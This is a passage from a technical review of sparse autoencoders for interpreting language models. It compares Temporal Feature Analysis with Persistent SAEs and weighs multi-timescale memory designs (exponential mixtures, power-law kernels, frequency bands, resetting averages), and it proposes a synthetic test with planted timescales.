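Lubana and colleagues criticize ordinary SAEs for more than their lack of memory. The training objective treats every token separately and alike, so it assumes that features are independent from token to token and that the number of active features has the same distribution at token 10 as at token 500.

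The researchers tested this by estimating how many directions the hidden states use at each position. They took the hidden states at one position in many texts, averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs, and divided one by that average. States spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions would give an estimate of 50, because two of them would share a direction one time in 50. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose steadily along the text, but it stayed nearly flat when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each text.

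Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE must sometimes use different features for almost identical hidden states if its limit on active features is too small for the number of directions. A topic that stays the same could then appear as a series of short-lived features. BatchTopK reduces the problem because it fixes only the average number of active features, so later tokens can have more.

The argument shows that ordinary SAEs have no incentive to find persistent features, but their features can still inherit persistence from the hidden states.

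An exponential memory addresses only part of the objection. A Persistent SAE uses the same λ throughout a text, but the correlations between hidden states change with position, so the best λ near the start may be wrong further on. Lubana and colleagues provide good evidence that position matters, but they measured those correlations only at lags of 5 to 20 tokens, so their result doesn't show whether the long tail is a power law.

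They report that up to 80 per cent of the variance of a hidden state lies within the space spanned by the 500 before it. They calculated this by finding the weighted sum of those earlier states that came closest to the current one, with weights of any size or sign. Even unrelated vectors would produce some overlap. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random vectors would capture 22 per cent of a random target. Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so 500 from an unrelated document should capture more than that. They also used the current hidden state to choose the weights, so the figure measures overlap with the past, not how well one could forecast the next state.

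### Splitting the hidden state in two

Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) to separate what a hidden state shares with its context from what is new.

1. An encoder turns the current hidden state and all earlier ones into lists of activations, without forcing them to be sparse.
2. An attention module compares the current list with each earlier one and gives every earlier token a weight. The weights are positive and add up to one.
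3. The weighted combination of the earlier tokens becomes the predicted code, and the dictionary turns it into the predicted part of the hidden state.
4. An ordinary SAE encodes the remainder. This is the novel code, and only a few of its entries are active.
5. Training adjusts everything together so that the two parts add up to the hidden state.

"Predicted" is a slightly generous word, since the current hidden state helps to choose the weights.

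A Persistent SAE similarly separates what it carries over from what the current token adds, but it uses a fixed rule for each feature instead of the attention module.

Attention is far more flexible than that rule. It computes a score for each earlier token and makes the weight proportional to the exponential of the score. A score of τ ln λ gives the weight λ^τ, which is an exponential memory. A score of −β ln τ gives τ^(−β), which is a power law. Attention can produce any other set of positive weights by using their logarithms as scores. But if the scores depend only on the hidden states, the module can weight tokens by distance only to the extent that the hidden states encode their positions.

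Attention weights can also depend on content. If a match report turns to the weather for 300 tokens and then returns to the football, an exponential memory with λ = 0.918 retains less than a hundred-billionth of the first football passage. Attention can put most of its weight on that passage and skip the weather. No fixed kernel, whether exponential or power-law, can do this.

### The cost of a dense prediction

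The predicted code can have thousands of active entries, too many to read as a short list of features. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters by letting each tool's decoder use only its largest entries. The table gives the share of variance explained.

| Entries used | TFA, Pythia | TFA, Gemma | Persistent SAE, Pythia | Persistent SAE, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.238 | 0.294 | 0.921 | 0.689 |
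| 320 | 0.703 | 0.369 | 0.933 | 0.725 |
| All | 0.913 | 0.623 | 0.933 | 0.725 |

"All" means about 2,700 entries per token for TFA on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma. The predicted code may still have a compact description. Lubana and colleagues found that it varies along only about 20 to 30 independent directions, compared with roughly 400 for the novel code. But those directions mix many dictionary entries, and someone would have to interpret them from scratch.

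It is also unclear how much of the predicted part depends on the particular text. On Gemma, the predicted part accounted for 74 to 81 per cent of the size of the reconstruction but explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, while the novel part explained about 65 per cent. A component that is the same in every hidden state adds to the size but explains no variance, so much of the predicted part may be a constant. The earlier 80 per cent figure was a share of variance, although Lubana and colleagues treat the predicted part's share of the size as agreeing with it.

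The timescales also become harder to read. The tool's memory is in the attention weights, which differ for every token, so there are no λ values to sort features by. This removes the risk of misreading λ, but a user looking for long-lasting features has to measure their duration some other way.

### Stories, garden paths and dialogue

Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with sudden changes of event. After subtracting the average, they compared the codes at every pair of tokens. The predicted codes were much more similar within an event than across events. The novel codes and the codes from ordinary SAEs showed little similarity within or across events, and clustering them mostly grouped tokens by wording.

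They also split the hidden states into parts that vary slowly and quickly along the text, then scored from 0 to 1 how closely each code's pattern of similarities matched each part.

| Code | Match to slow part | Match to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| TFA, predicted | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Garden-path sentences lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Clustering the predicted codes grouped the words by the correct reading, while clustering ordinary SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one. The similarity between the subject and the verb was nearly the same in both versions when measured with the predicted code, but it changed a lot with the other codes.

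The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations from a chat version of Gemma that the tools were not trained on. On a two-dimensional map, the predicted code separated the user's words from the assistant's and moved smoothly through each conversation. A measure of how much the path winds was about 2 for the predicted code and 25 to 30 for the novel code and ordinary SAEs.

These results have the same weakness as the four-sentence test of the Persistent SAE, because the predicted code is a weighted average of the past. Averaging alone would make the code change slowly, smooth its path and raise the similarity within events. It would also make the code less sensitive to a single changed word, which could explain the steady similarities in the garden-path test. Running the same tests on a plain or exponential average of an ordinary SAE's features would show how much attention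 adds.

A further experiment provides some evidence beyond smoothness. The researchers fed the model random walks over a grid of nine words, where only the context showed which words were neighbours. They replaced part of the last hidden state with the predicted code's representation of a different word. For four of the nine words, the model's next-word predictions shifted as expected from the grid. Using the novel code instead also worked for two of those four, while ordinary SAEs gave essentially no control.

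None of the tests covers a very long range. The stories were mostly under 150 tokens, and the garden-path sentences were 20 to 40. The longest test used 500-word walks, which cover only the range of the Persistent SAE's own experiments.

### The comparison with the Persistent SAE

Luo and colleagues trained TFA with the same dictionary size and number of training tokens as their own tool, the Persistent SAE. TFA explained less of the variance on both Pythia (0.91 against 0.93) and Gemma (0.62 against 0.73). Its novel code also scored lower for automatic explanations, with 0.74 on Pythia and 0.78 on Gemma, compared with the Persistent SAE's best scores of 0.93 and 0.89. TFA needed about 1.07 billion extra parameters, and the Persistent SAE needed 16,384.

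This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and it conflicts with the original results. Lubana and colleagues found that TFA explained 73 to 79 per cent of the variance on Gemma, depending on the kind of text, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. They trained on a billion tokens, about twice as many as Luo and colleagues used. They also warn that the two parts of the tool compete during training, and that the novel part sometimes takes over and makes the prediction useless. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama until they switched to BatchTopK. A weak result from one new training run could therefore be due more to that run than to TFA's design.

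The parameter count matters less because Lubana and colleagues report that a much narrower attention module reconstructs about as well. The count matches four square matrices with 16,384 rows each, the size the module needs to work at the full width of the dictionary. At a width of 256, the four matrices would have about 17 million parameters in total.

The choice of layer may matter more. At about 80 per cent of Llama's depth, the novel part became dominant, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that is no longer needed. This is in tension with Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding that correlations are longest in the deepest layers, though much of that correlation was a constant offset.

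Lubana and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the comparison, and no third group appears to have repeated it. The objection to the dense code doesn't depend on who is right about reconstruction, because the predicted part is dense according to both papers.

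## What would memories with several timescales do differently?

A Persistent SAE gives each feature a single rate of forgetting. Temporal Feature Analysis uses attention weights that can follow any pattern but don't give a timescale that can be read off directly. Other memories fall between the two, following a simple rule while covering a range of timescales. They can keep several exponentials per feature, use a power law, split the signal into frequency bands, or reset when a span of text ends.

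All four have precedents in other sequence models, but they are mostly untried in SAEs. No published SAE appears to give a feature several exponentials, a power-law kernel or a learned reset. The closest existing examples are the turn-averaged SAEs of Der and colleagues, which start a new average at every turn of a conversation. One of their variants also splits the hidden state into two frequency bands. The claims about SAEs below are therefore mostly inferred from the update rules.

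### Several exponentials per feature

The smallest change to a Persistent SAE is to feed each feature's token-wise activation a into several running averages instead of one:

$$s_i^{(t)}=\lambda_i\,s_i^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_i)\,a^{(t)},\qquad \lambda_i=e^{-1/2^i},\qquad h^{(t)}=\sum_{i=0}^{9}w_i\,s_i^{(t)}$$

The ten averages have fixed time constants of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 tokens, and training adjusts only the weights w. The decoder still receives one number per feature, so the result is as sparse as before.

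Training can stall when it has to lengthen a memory. Fixing the time constants avoids this because the slow averages exist from the start, and the gradient for each weight depends on the average's current value. Mahto and colleagues relied on this in their LSTM. They trained on sequences of at most 70 words, but some units had fixed time constants in the thousands, and this type of network carries its state over from one sequence to the next. A Persistent SAE could also carry its state over instead of starting every sequence empty.

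This design should help most with features that respond briefly to a word and also follow a topic, because a mixture can weight both the fastest average and a slow one.

Using several timescales requires modest extra resources. With 16,384 features, the tool carries 163,840 numbers from token to token instead of 16,384. The weights add about 0.2 per cent to the 75.5 million parameters of the Gemma SAE. Training is more demanding but manageable, since a batch of 2,040 tokens needs about 334 million stored values if none are skipped.

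The weights would be hard to interpret, though. Even if the activations were random, averages with time constants of 64 and 128 tokens would have a correlation of 0.94. Very different sets of weights could then fit equally well, and the same feature might appear to last 64 tokens in one training run and 256 in another. Spacing the time constants by a factor of eight lowers the correlation between neighboring averages to 0.63 and still allows a close fit to a power law. The tool therefore doesn't need a time constant at every doubling, and four or five averages would probably be enough.

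### Power-law memories

A power-law kernel can be built directly by fractional integration, a standard method in the study of long-memory time series. The weight on an activation k tokens old follows a simple recursion:

$$\psi_0=1,\qquad \psi_k=\psi_{k-1}\,\frac{k-1+d}{k}$$

For large k, these weights fall as k to the power d − 1, and their exponent should differ from that of the correlations. If the activations were independent, a state with β = 0.32 would need d = 0.34, and the weights would fall with an exponent of 0.66. If the activations already had slow correlations, the state would need less memory.

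Unlike an exponential average, this sum can't be updated from its previous value, so the tool has to keep the old activations. An SAE has fewer to keep than most networks because only about 20 features are active per token, so a 256-token text produces about 5,120 activations. Storing them takes less space than the ten exponentials until a text reaches about 8,000 tokens. The weights also add up to infinity, so a steady activation would make the sum grow without limit. Dividing by the total weight so far prevents this by turning the sum into an average.

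Each feature would learn an exponent instead of λ. This suits features with no typical duration, such as a character's name that recurs within sentences, scenes and whole chapters. The drawback is that the state never fully clears, so a moderate value can mean either that the topic is weakly present now or that it was strongly present a while ago.

Scale-invariant memory resolves this ambiguity by keeping several numbers, each for a different distance into the past. Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSITH*, give the weight that a node centred on lag T places on an input from lag x as

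$$\Phi_k\!\left(\frac{x}{T}\right)\propto\left(\frac{x}{T}\right)^{k}e^{-k\,x/T}$$

The weight peaks at x = T, and the width of the peak grows in proportion to T. A node for 10 tokens ago is precise to a few tokens, but a node for 200 tokens ago is precise only to about 50. The lags form a geometric series, so a few nodes cover a wide range. In one experiment by Jacques and colleagues, 13 nodes per layer were enough for lags up to 4,320 steps. The network learned to add two numbers placed at random points in sequences of up to 5,000 steps, a task on which an LSTM struggled.

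This memory is closely related to the mixture of exponentials. *Predicting the future with a scale-invariant temporal memory for the past* (2021) credits Shankar and Howard with a way to build it from leaky integrators, which are exponential averages, with a spectrum of time constants. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* (2017) reports that combining these averages in an extra step shows more clearly how long ago a feature was active. The exponentials therefore already contain the timing information, but a simple weighted sum doesn't show it. The combining step subtracts nearly equal numbers, which causes numerical errors for narrow peaks, so Jacques and colleagues computed the sums over the past directly in their experiments.

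Stretching the input in time moves the pattern along the nodes without changing its shape, as *A deep convolutional neural network that is invariant to time rescaling* (2021) describes. A tool with this property could recognise the same sequence of topics in a short news item and a long article. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) uses a version with 50 filters between 1 and 81 time steps. Using 50 filters for each SAE feature would require carrying or recomputing 819,200 numbers at each token.

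Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, take another route and summarise the past by the coefficients of a polynomial. If recent inputs count exponentially more and the polynomial is just a constant, their method reduces to an exponential average, so the Persistent SAE is its simplest case. In the variant called LegS, the entire history counts equally. Its first coefficient is a plain running mean:

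$$c_{k+1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)c_k+\frac{1}{k}\,f_k$$

Further coefficients record whether the input has been rising or falling, then finer changes. The computation per token grows only linearly with the number of coefficients. LegS has no timescale to set, and it beat other recurrent networks by 25 to 40 per cent on movement data recorded at speeds absent from training. It is a good candidate for features that describe a whole document, such as the language it is written in. But it reacts slowly late in a long text. At token 500, a new activation has a weight of only 0.2 per cent in the running mean.

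The closest precedent for a learnable power-law memory is the forget gate of Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021), in *Slower is Better*. With their gate, the share of its state that a unit loses at each step depends on the time since a reference point k, which a learned reset gate can move to the present:

$$f_t=\left(\frac{t-k_t+1}{t-k_t+\varepsilon}\right)^{-p},\qquad c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+(1-f_t)\,\tilde c_t$$

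Here c is the stored value, c̃ is the new input, and p is a learned exponent. The constant ε, set to 0.001, keeps the gradient from becoming infinite at a reset.

This rule suits topics that become less likely to end the longer they last. Suppose topic lengths have a heavy tail, with the chance of lasting longer than n tokens proportional to n^−1.32. A topic that has lasted 300 tokens then has a 40 per cent chance of lasting another 300. Its risk of ending at the next token is about 0.4 per cent and falls as the topic continues, whereas an exponential memory assumes a constant risk.

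The results are encouraging but modest. Chien and colleagues gave networks ten symbols to reproduce after a delay. With a delay of 500 steps, the ordinary LSTM failed and the power-law version succeeded. At 1,000 steps, an LSTM with exponential timescales set to suit the delay learned about as quickly as the power-law version, which suggests that a suitable range of timescales matters more than an exact power law. On text, the power-law version did only slightly better than the ordinary LSTM. It reached 1.420 bits per character on the Penn Treebank, against 1.426, and classified 88.1 per cent of film reviews correctly, against 86.8 per cent. The gain on reviews came from those longer than about 150 words.

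The gate also depends heavily on its resets. With p = 0.32, a unit that has gone 100 tokens without a reset takes in only 0.3 per cent of a new input. Because of ε, a reset doesn't fully clear the state, and the slowest features would keep the most of their old value. A reset leaves 11 per cent of it when p is 0.32, and 27 per cent when p is 0.19, the average that Chien and colleagues found for the 500-step delay.

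### Frequency bands

A sum of waves can represent a feature's activations along a text, with slow waves for gradual changes and fast ones for changes from word to word. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) did this for each number in the hidden states of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They used a cosine transform to split each number's values along the text into five frequency bands, then trained probes on each band separately.

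The periods in their table are too short by a factor of four, because the cosine with index k completes k/2 cycles over the input. The periods below come from applying their formula to inputs of 512 tokens.

| Band | Scale the paper associates with it | Period in tokens | Task on which it was the best band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Word | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | Clause | 8–30 | None |
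| Mid | Sentence | 31–114 | Type of utterance in a dialogue |
| Mid-low | Paragraph | 128–512 | None |
| Low | Document | 1,024, plus the constant average | Topic |

The low band did much better on topics than the unfiltered hidden states, so the faster changes evidently hurt performance. But this band contains little more than the document average and a gradual drift, and every test document had a single topic label, so a plain average might have done as well.

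Tamkin and colleagues then trained BERT further with a "prism layer", which restricts each fifth of the hidden state to one band. Accuracy rose from 32.2 to 51.0 per cent on topics and from 47.1 to 54.0 on types of utterance, but fell from 95.9 to 94.4 on parts of speech. The model also became better at predicting words in the middle of a masked stretch of 100 tokens, where it had no nearby context. So forcing part of a network to change slowly can make it use distant text. An SAE version would have to assign features to bands in advance, which learning λ was partly meant to avoid.

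The cosine transform needs the whole text, so its value at token 10 depends on token 500. A tool that reads from left to right can get similar bands by subtracting exponential averages:

$$a=(a-s_1)+(s_1-s_2)+\dots+(s_{n-1}-s_n)+s_n$$

Each bracketed term is a band, and s₁ to sₙ are averages with increasing time constants. The bands add up exactly to the original activation, so no information is lost. They require the same resources as the mixture of exponentials, but the decoder would need to receive each band separately to make use of the different timescales.

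The difference between a fast and a slow average is positive when a topic has just begun and negative when it has just stopped, so the bands can represent starts and ends. An exponential average can't do this at any λ, because all its weights are positive. But the negative values are a drawback, since most SAEs allow only positive activations, which people find easier to read.

Filtering can also remove useful information. In *The Hidden States Cookbook*, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to recognise what a bank customer wants. When they kept only the slowest 40 per cent of frequencies, the design that had done best on noisy text fell from 90.7 to 84.5 on clean questions, but only from 90.3 to 90.2 on questions surrounded by greetings and other filler. Customer questions are short, so the experiment is weak evidence about topics that last hundreds of tokens.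 The large drop is also suspicious, because a version that averaged the hidden states fell from 88.7 to 82.2 on the same clean questions, although a low-pass filter leaves the average over a whole sequence unchanged. Perhaps the filter mixed in the empty positions that pad a short input.

Frequency analysis can be useful even if the SAE is left unchanged. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) sorts the kernels of state space models into short-range and long-range ones by how their energy is spread over frequencies. Applied to the recorded activations of any SAE's features, the same measures would rank the features by timescale without depending on λ. In a short text, though, a very slow feature can't be distinguished from a constant one.

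### A memory that resets

Smooth forgetting is a poor match for anything with a definite end, such as a quotation, a block of code or one speaker's turn. A resetting memory can average everything since the last boundary and then start again:

$$h^{(t)}=h^{(t-1)}+\frac{a^{(t)}-h^{(t-1)}}{n_t}$$

Here n is the number of tokens since the boundary, counting the current one. At the first token of a new span, n is 1 and the old state disappears. This is the running mean from LegS, except that n restarts at each boundary.

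The resetting average keeps improving within a span. Suppose a topic has a true strength of 1, and the encoder detects it on a random half of the tokens with a strength of 2. An exponential average with λ = 0.918 has a typical error of 0.21, however long the topic lasts. The resetting average reaches that error after 23 tokens and half of it after about 94. It also doesn't fade slowly when the span ends, so making a feature steadier within a span no longer means larger errors at its edges. Long features with sharp edges, which a single λ is likely to miss or shorten, should benefit most.

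The transformer that Cagnetta and Acevedo trained on an artificial hierarchy gives some support to this design, because it mostly kept a hidden symbol until the symbol's block was complete. Chien and colleagues found something similar in their delay task, where about a fifth of the units held the information and reset only when it was time to reproduce the symbols, while most of the others reset constantly.

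The span average in a turn-averaged SAE captures what the turn is about but loses the details that make it unique. Der and colleagues had a judge model compare lists of feature descriptions with a summary of the turn, and the turn-averaged list was more complete in 88 per cent of comparisons. But when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with the strongest features from an ordinary SAE.

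The two-band variant subtracts the turn's average from each hidden state and trains a separate SAE on each part. With 128 active features in total, its error on single tokens was 0.212, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE. A nested version, which trains half of one shared dictionary to reconstruct the average, had an error of 0.167. An SAE can therefore represent both scales with little loss of accuracy. However, these SAEs use an average over the whole turn, including later tokens, so they aren't a running memory.

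Ordinary prose doesn't have marked boundaries, and a sentence feature needs different boundaries from a topic feature. If every feature had its own learned gate, each gate would need the whole hidden state as input. On Gemma-2-2B, that would add about 38 million weights, half as many as the SAE already has. Eight shared gates would need only about 18,000 weights, and each feature could use the gate that suits it.

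If the reset gate wrongly resets at a random 1 per cent of tokens, a 300-token topic has a 95 per cent chance of losing its state at least once. Averaged over many texts, the surviving memory falls by 1 per cent per token. This is the exponential decay that the gate was meant to replace, with a time constant of about 100 tokens.

### A topic that pauses and returns

Suppose an article discusses football for 300 tokens, turns to the weather for 100 and then returns to football. For simplicity, the football feature's token-wise activation is 1 in both football passages and 0 in the weather passage. The table shows what each memory holds.

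| Memory | Token 300, football ends | Token 350, mid-pause | Token 400, pause ends | Token 410, football is back | Token 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential, λ = 0.918 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Mixture: 8-token average | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Mixture: 64-token average | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Mixture: 512-token average | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
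| Fractional integration, d = 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Scale-invariant node, 10 tokens ago | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Scale-invariant node, 200 tokens ago | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| LegS, first coefficient | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Band: 8-token minus 64-token average | 0.01 | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Average that resets at each change | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

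The scale-invariant rows use k = 15. The mixture rows are three of the ten averages, before weighting.

At token 400, the single exponential has completely lost the first football passage, so when football returns, its state doesn't distinguish this article from one mentioning football for the first time. The 64-token average still holds a trace of the passage but responds slowly to the return. Fractional integration both remembers the passage and responds to the return reasonably well, because its weights fall steeply at first and slowly afterwards. It keeps 0.38 through the pause and climbs to 0.64 within ten tokens.

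The two scale-invariant nodes show the pause most clearly. Together they show that football is absent now but was present about 200 tokens ago. The band shows the change instead. Its value is negative after football stops and positive when football returns.

The resetting average is exact for the current passage and retains nothing from the earlier one. It is best for reconstructing the hidden state, if football really has disappeared from that state, but the LegS average is better for identifying what the article is about. A hierarchical memory could serve both purposes, with one football feature that resets at each passage and another that lasts until the article ends. But the tool would have to learn that the weather passage is a digression and not a new article. Because the activation in this example is steady, any memory can only add error to the estimate of its current value. The example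 therefore shows what each state retains, but not the benefit of smoothing noisy activations.

### A test with planted timescales

Nobody knows the true timescales in natural text, so we would need an artificial data set to test which memory recovers timescales correctly. It might have 1,000 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space and present on about 2 per cent of tokens. Each hidden state would then be the sum of about 20 of these directions plus noise. The features would belong to four families of equal size.

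- Exponential features have the same chance of ending at every token, with average durations from 4 to 2,048 tokens.
- Mixture features have some episodes that average 8 tokens and others that average 512.
- Power-law features have heavy-tailed durations, with the exponent of 1.32 from the earlier example. Their correlations fall with β = 0.32.
- Span features belong to nested blocks of varying length. All the features of a block end together, and a separate direction in the hidden state marks the boundary.

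The data would need two versions. In the first, the hidden state contains every planted feature at every token, so an encoder can in principle work without a memory. In the second, each feature's direction appears in the input only in short bursts, but the reconstruction target always contains it, so the tool needs a memory to fill the gaps. Comparing results on the two versions would separate the effect of the memory's shape from that of the training objective, which favoured short memories when Luo and colleagues trained on real hidden states.

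The test would compare four SAEs, one with a single λ, one with five fixed exponentials, one with a learned power-law exponent, and one with eight shared reset gates. With 2,048 dictionary entries, each SAE has about 3.1 million parameters, not counting its memory. The five exponentials add about 8,000 more parameters than the single λ, and five extra dictionary entries in the single-λ SAE would offset the difference. All four SAEs would get the same number of new activations per token and pass one number per feature to the decoder.

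Training would use sequences of 256 tokens with silences of up to 128 tokens. The training data must include some long silences, since otherwise a long silence would show that the feature had ended. The test would use sequences of 4,096 tokens with silences of up to 1,024. For each planted feature, the researcher would find the best-matching SAE feature and compare the two features' states 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens after the last burst. A second score would be the rank correlation between each tool's learned timescale and the planted average duration. For the reset model, the timescale would be the average time between resets.

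| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| A single λ is as accurate as the others in every family, even at 1,024 tokens | The exponential shape does no harm |
| A single λ fails on mixture and power-law features, but five exponentials match the power-law model | One timescale per feature is too few, but an exact power law is unnecessary |
| The power-law model wins on power-law features, and only beyond the training window | The misfit is real but matters mainly in long texts |
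| The reset model wins on span features and loses its lead when the boundary signal is removed | Hierarchy matters more than slow decay |
| All the models learn short memories in the ordinary version and long ones in the version with silences | The training objective shortens the memories, whatever their shape |
| A single λ reconstructs well but ranks the planted durations badly | The tool works, and the danger lies in reading λ as a duration |

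Several of these results could occur together. For instance, a single λ might rank exponential features correctly but span features badly, so the comparison has to cover individual features as well as the average.

Planted data would show what each tool can recover, but not which family real features resemble. An intermediate test would train a small language model on text with known spans and run the four SAEs on its hidden states. Mahto and colleagues used a suitable language, made of two kinds of nested brackets, in which the distance between an opening bracket and its partner gives the true timescale. Their sequences had at most 200 symbols, and this test would need longer ones. If the reset model also performed best on these hidden states, without a planted boundary signal, that would be good evidence that language models themselves store information until a span ends.
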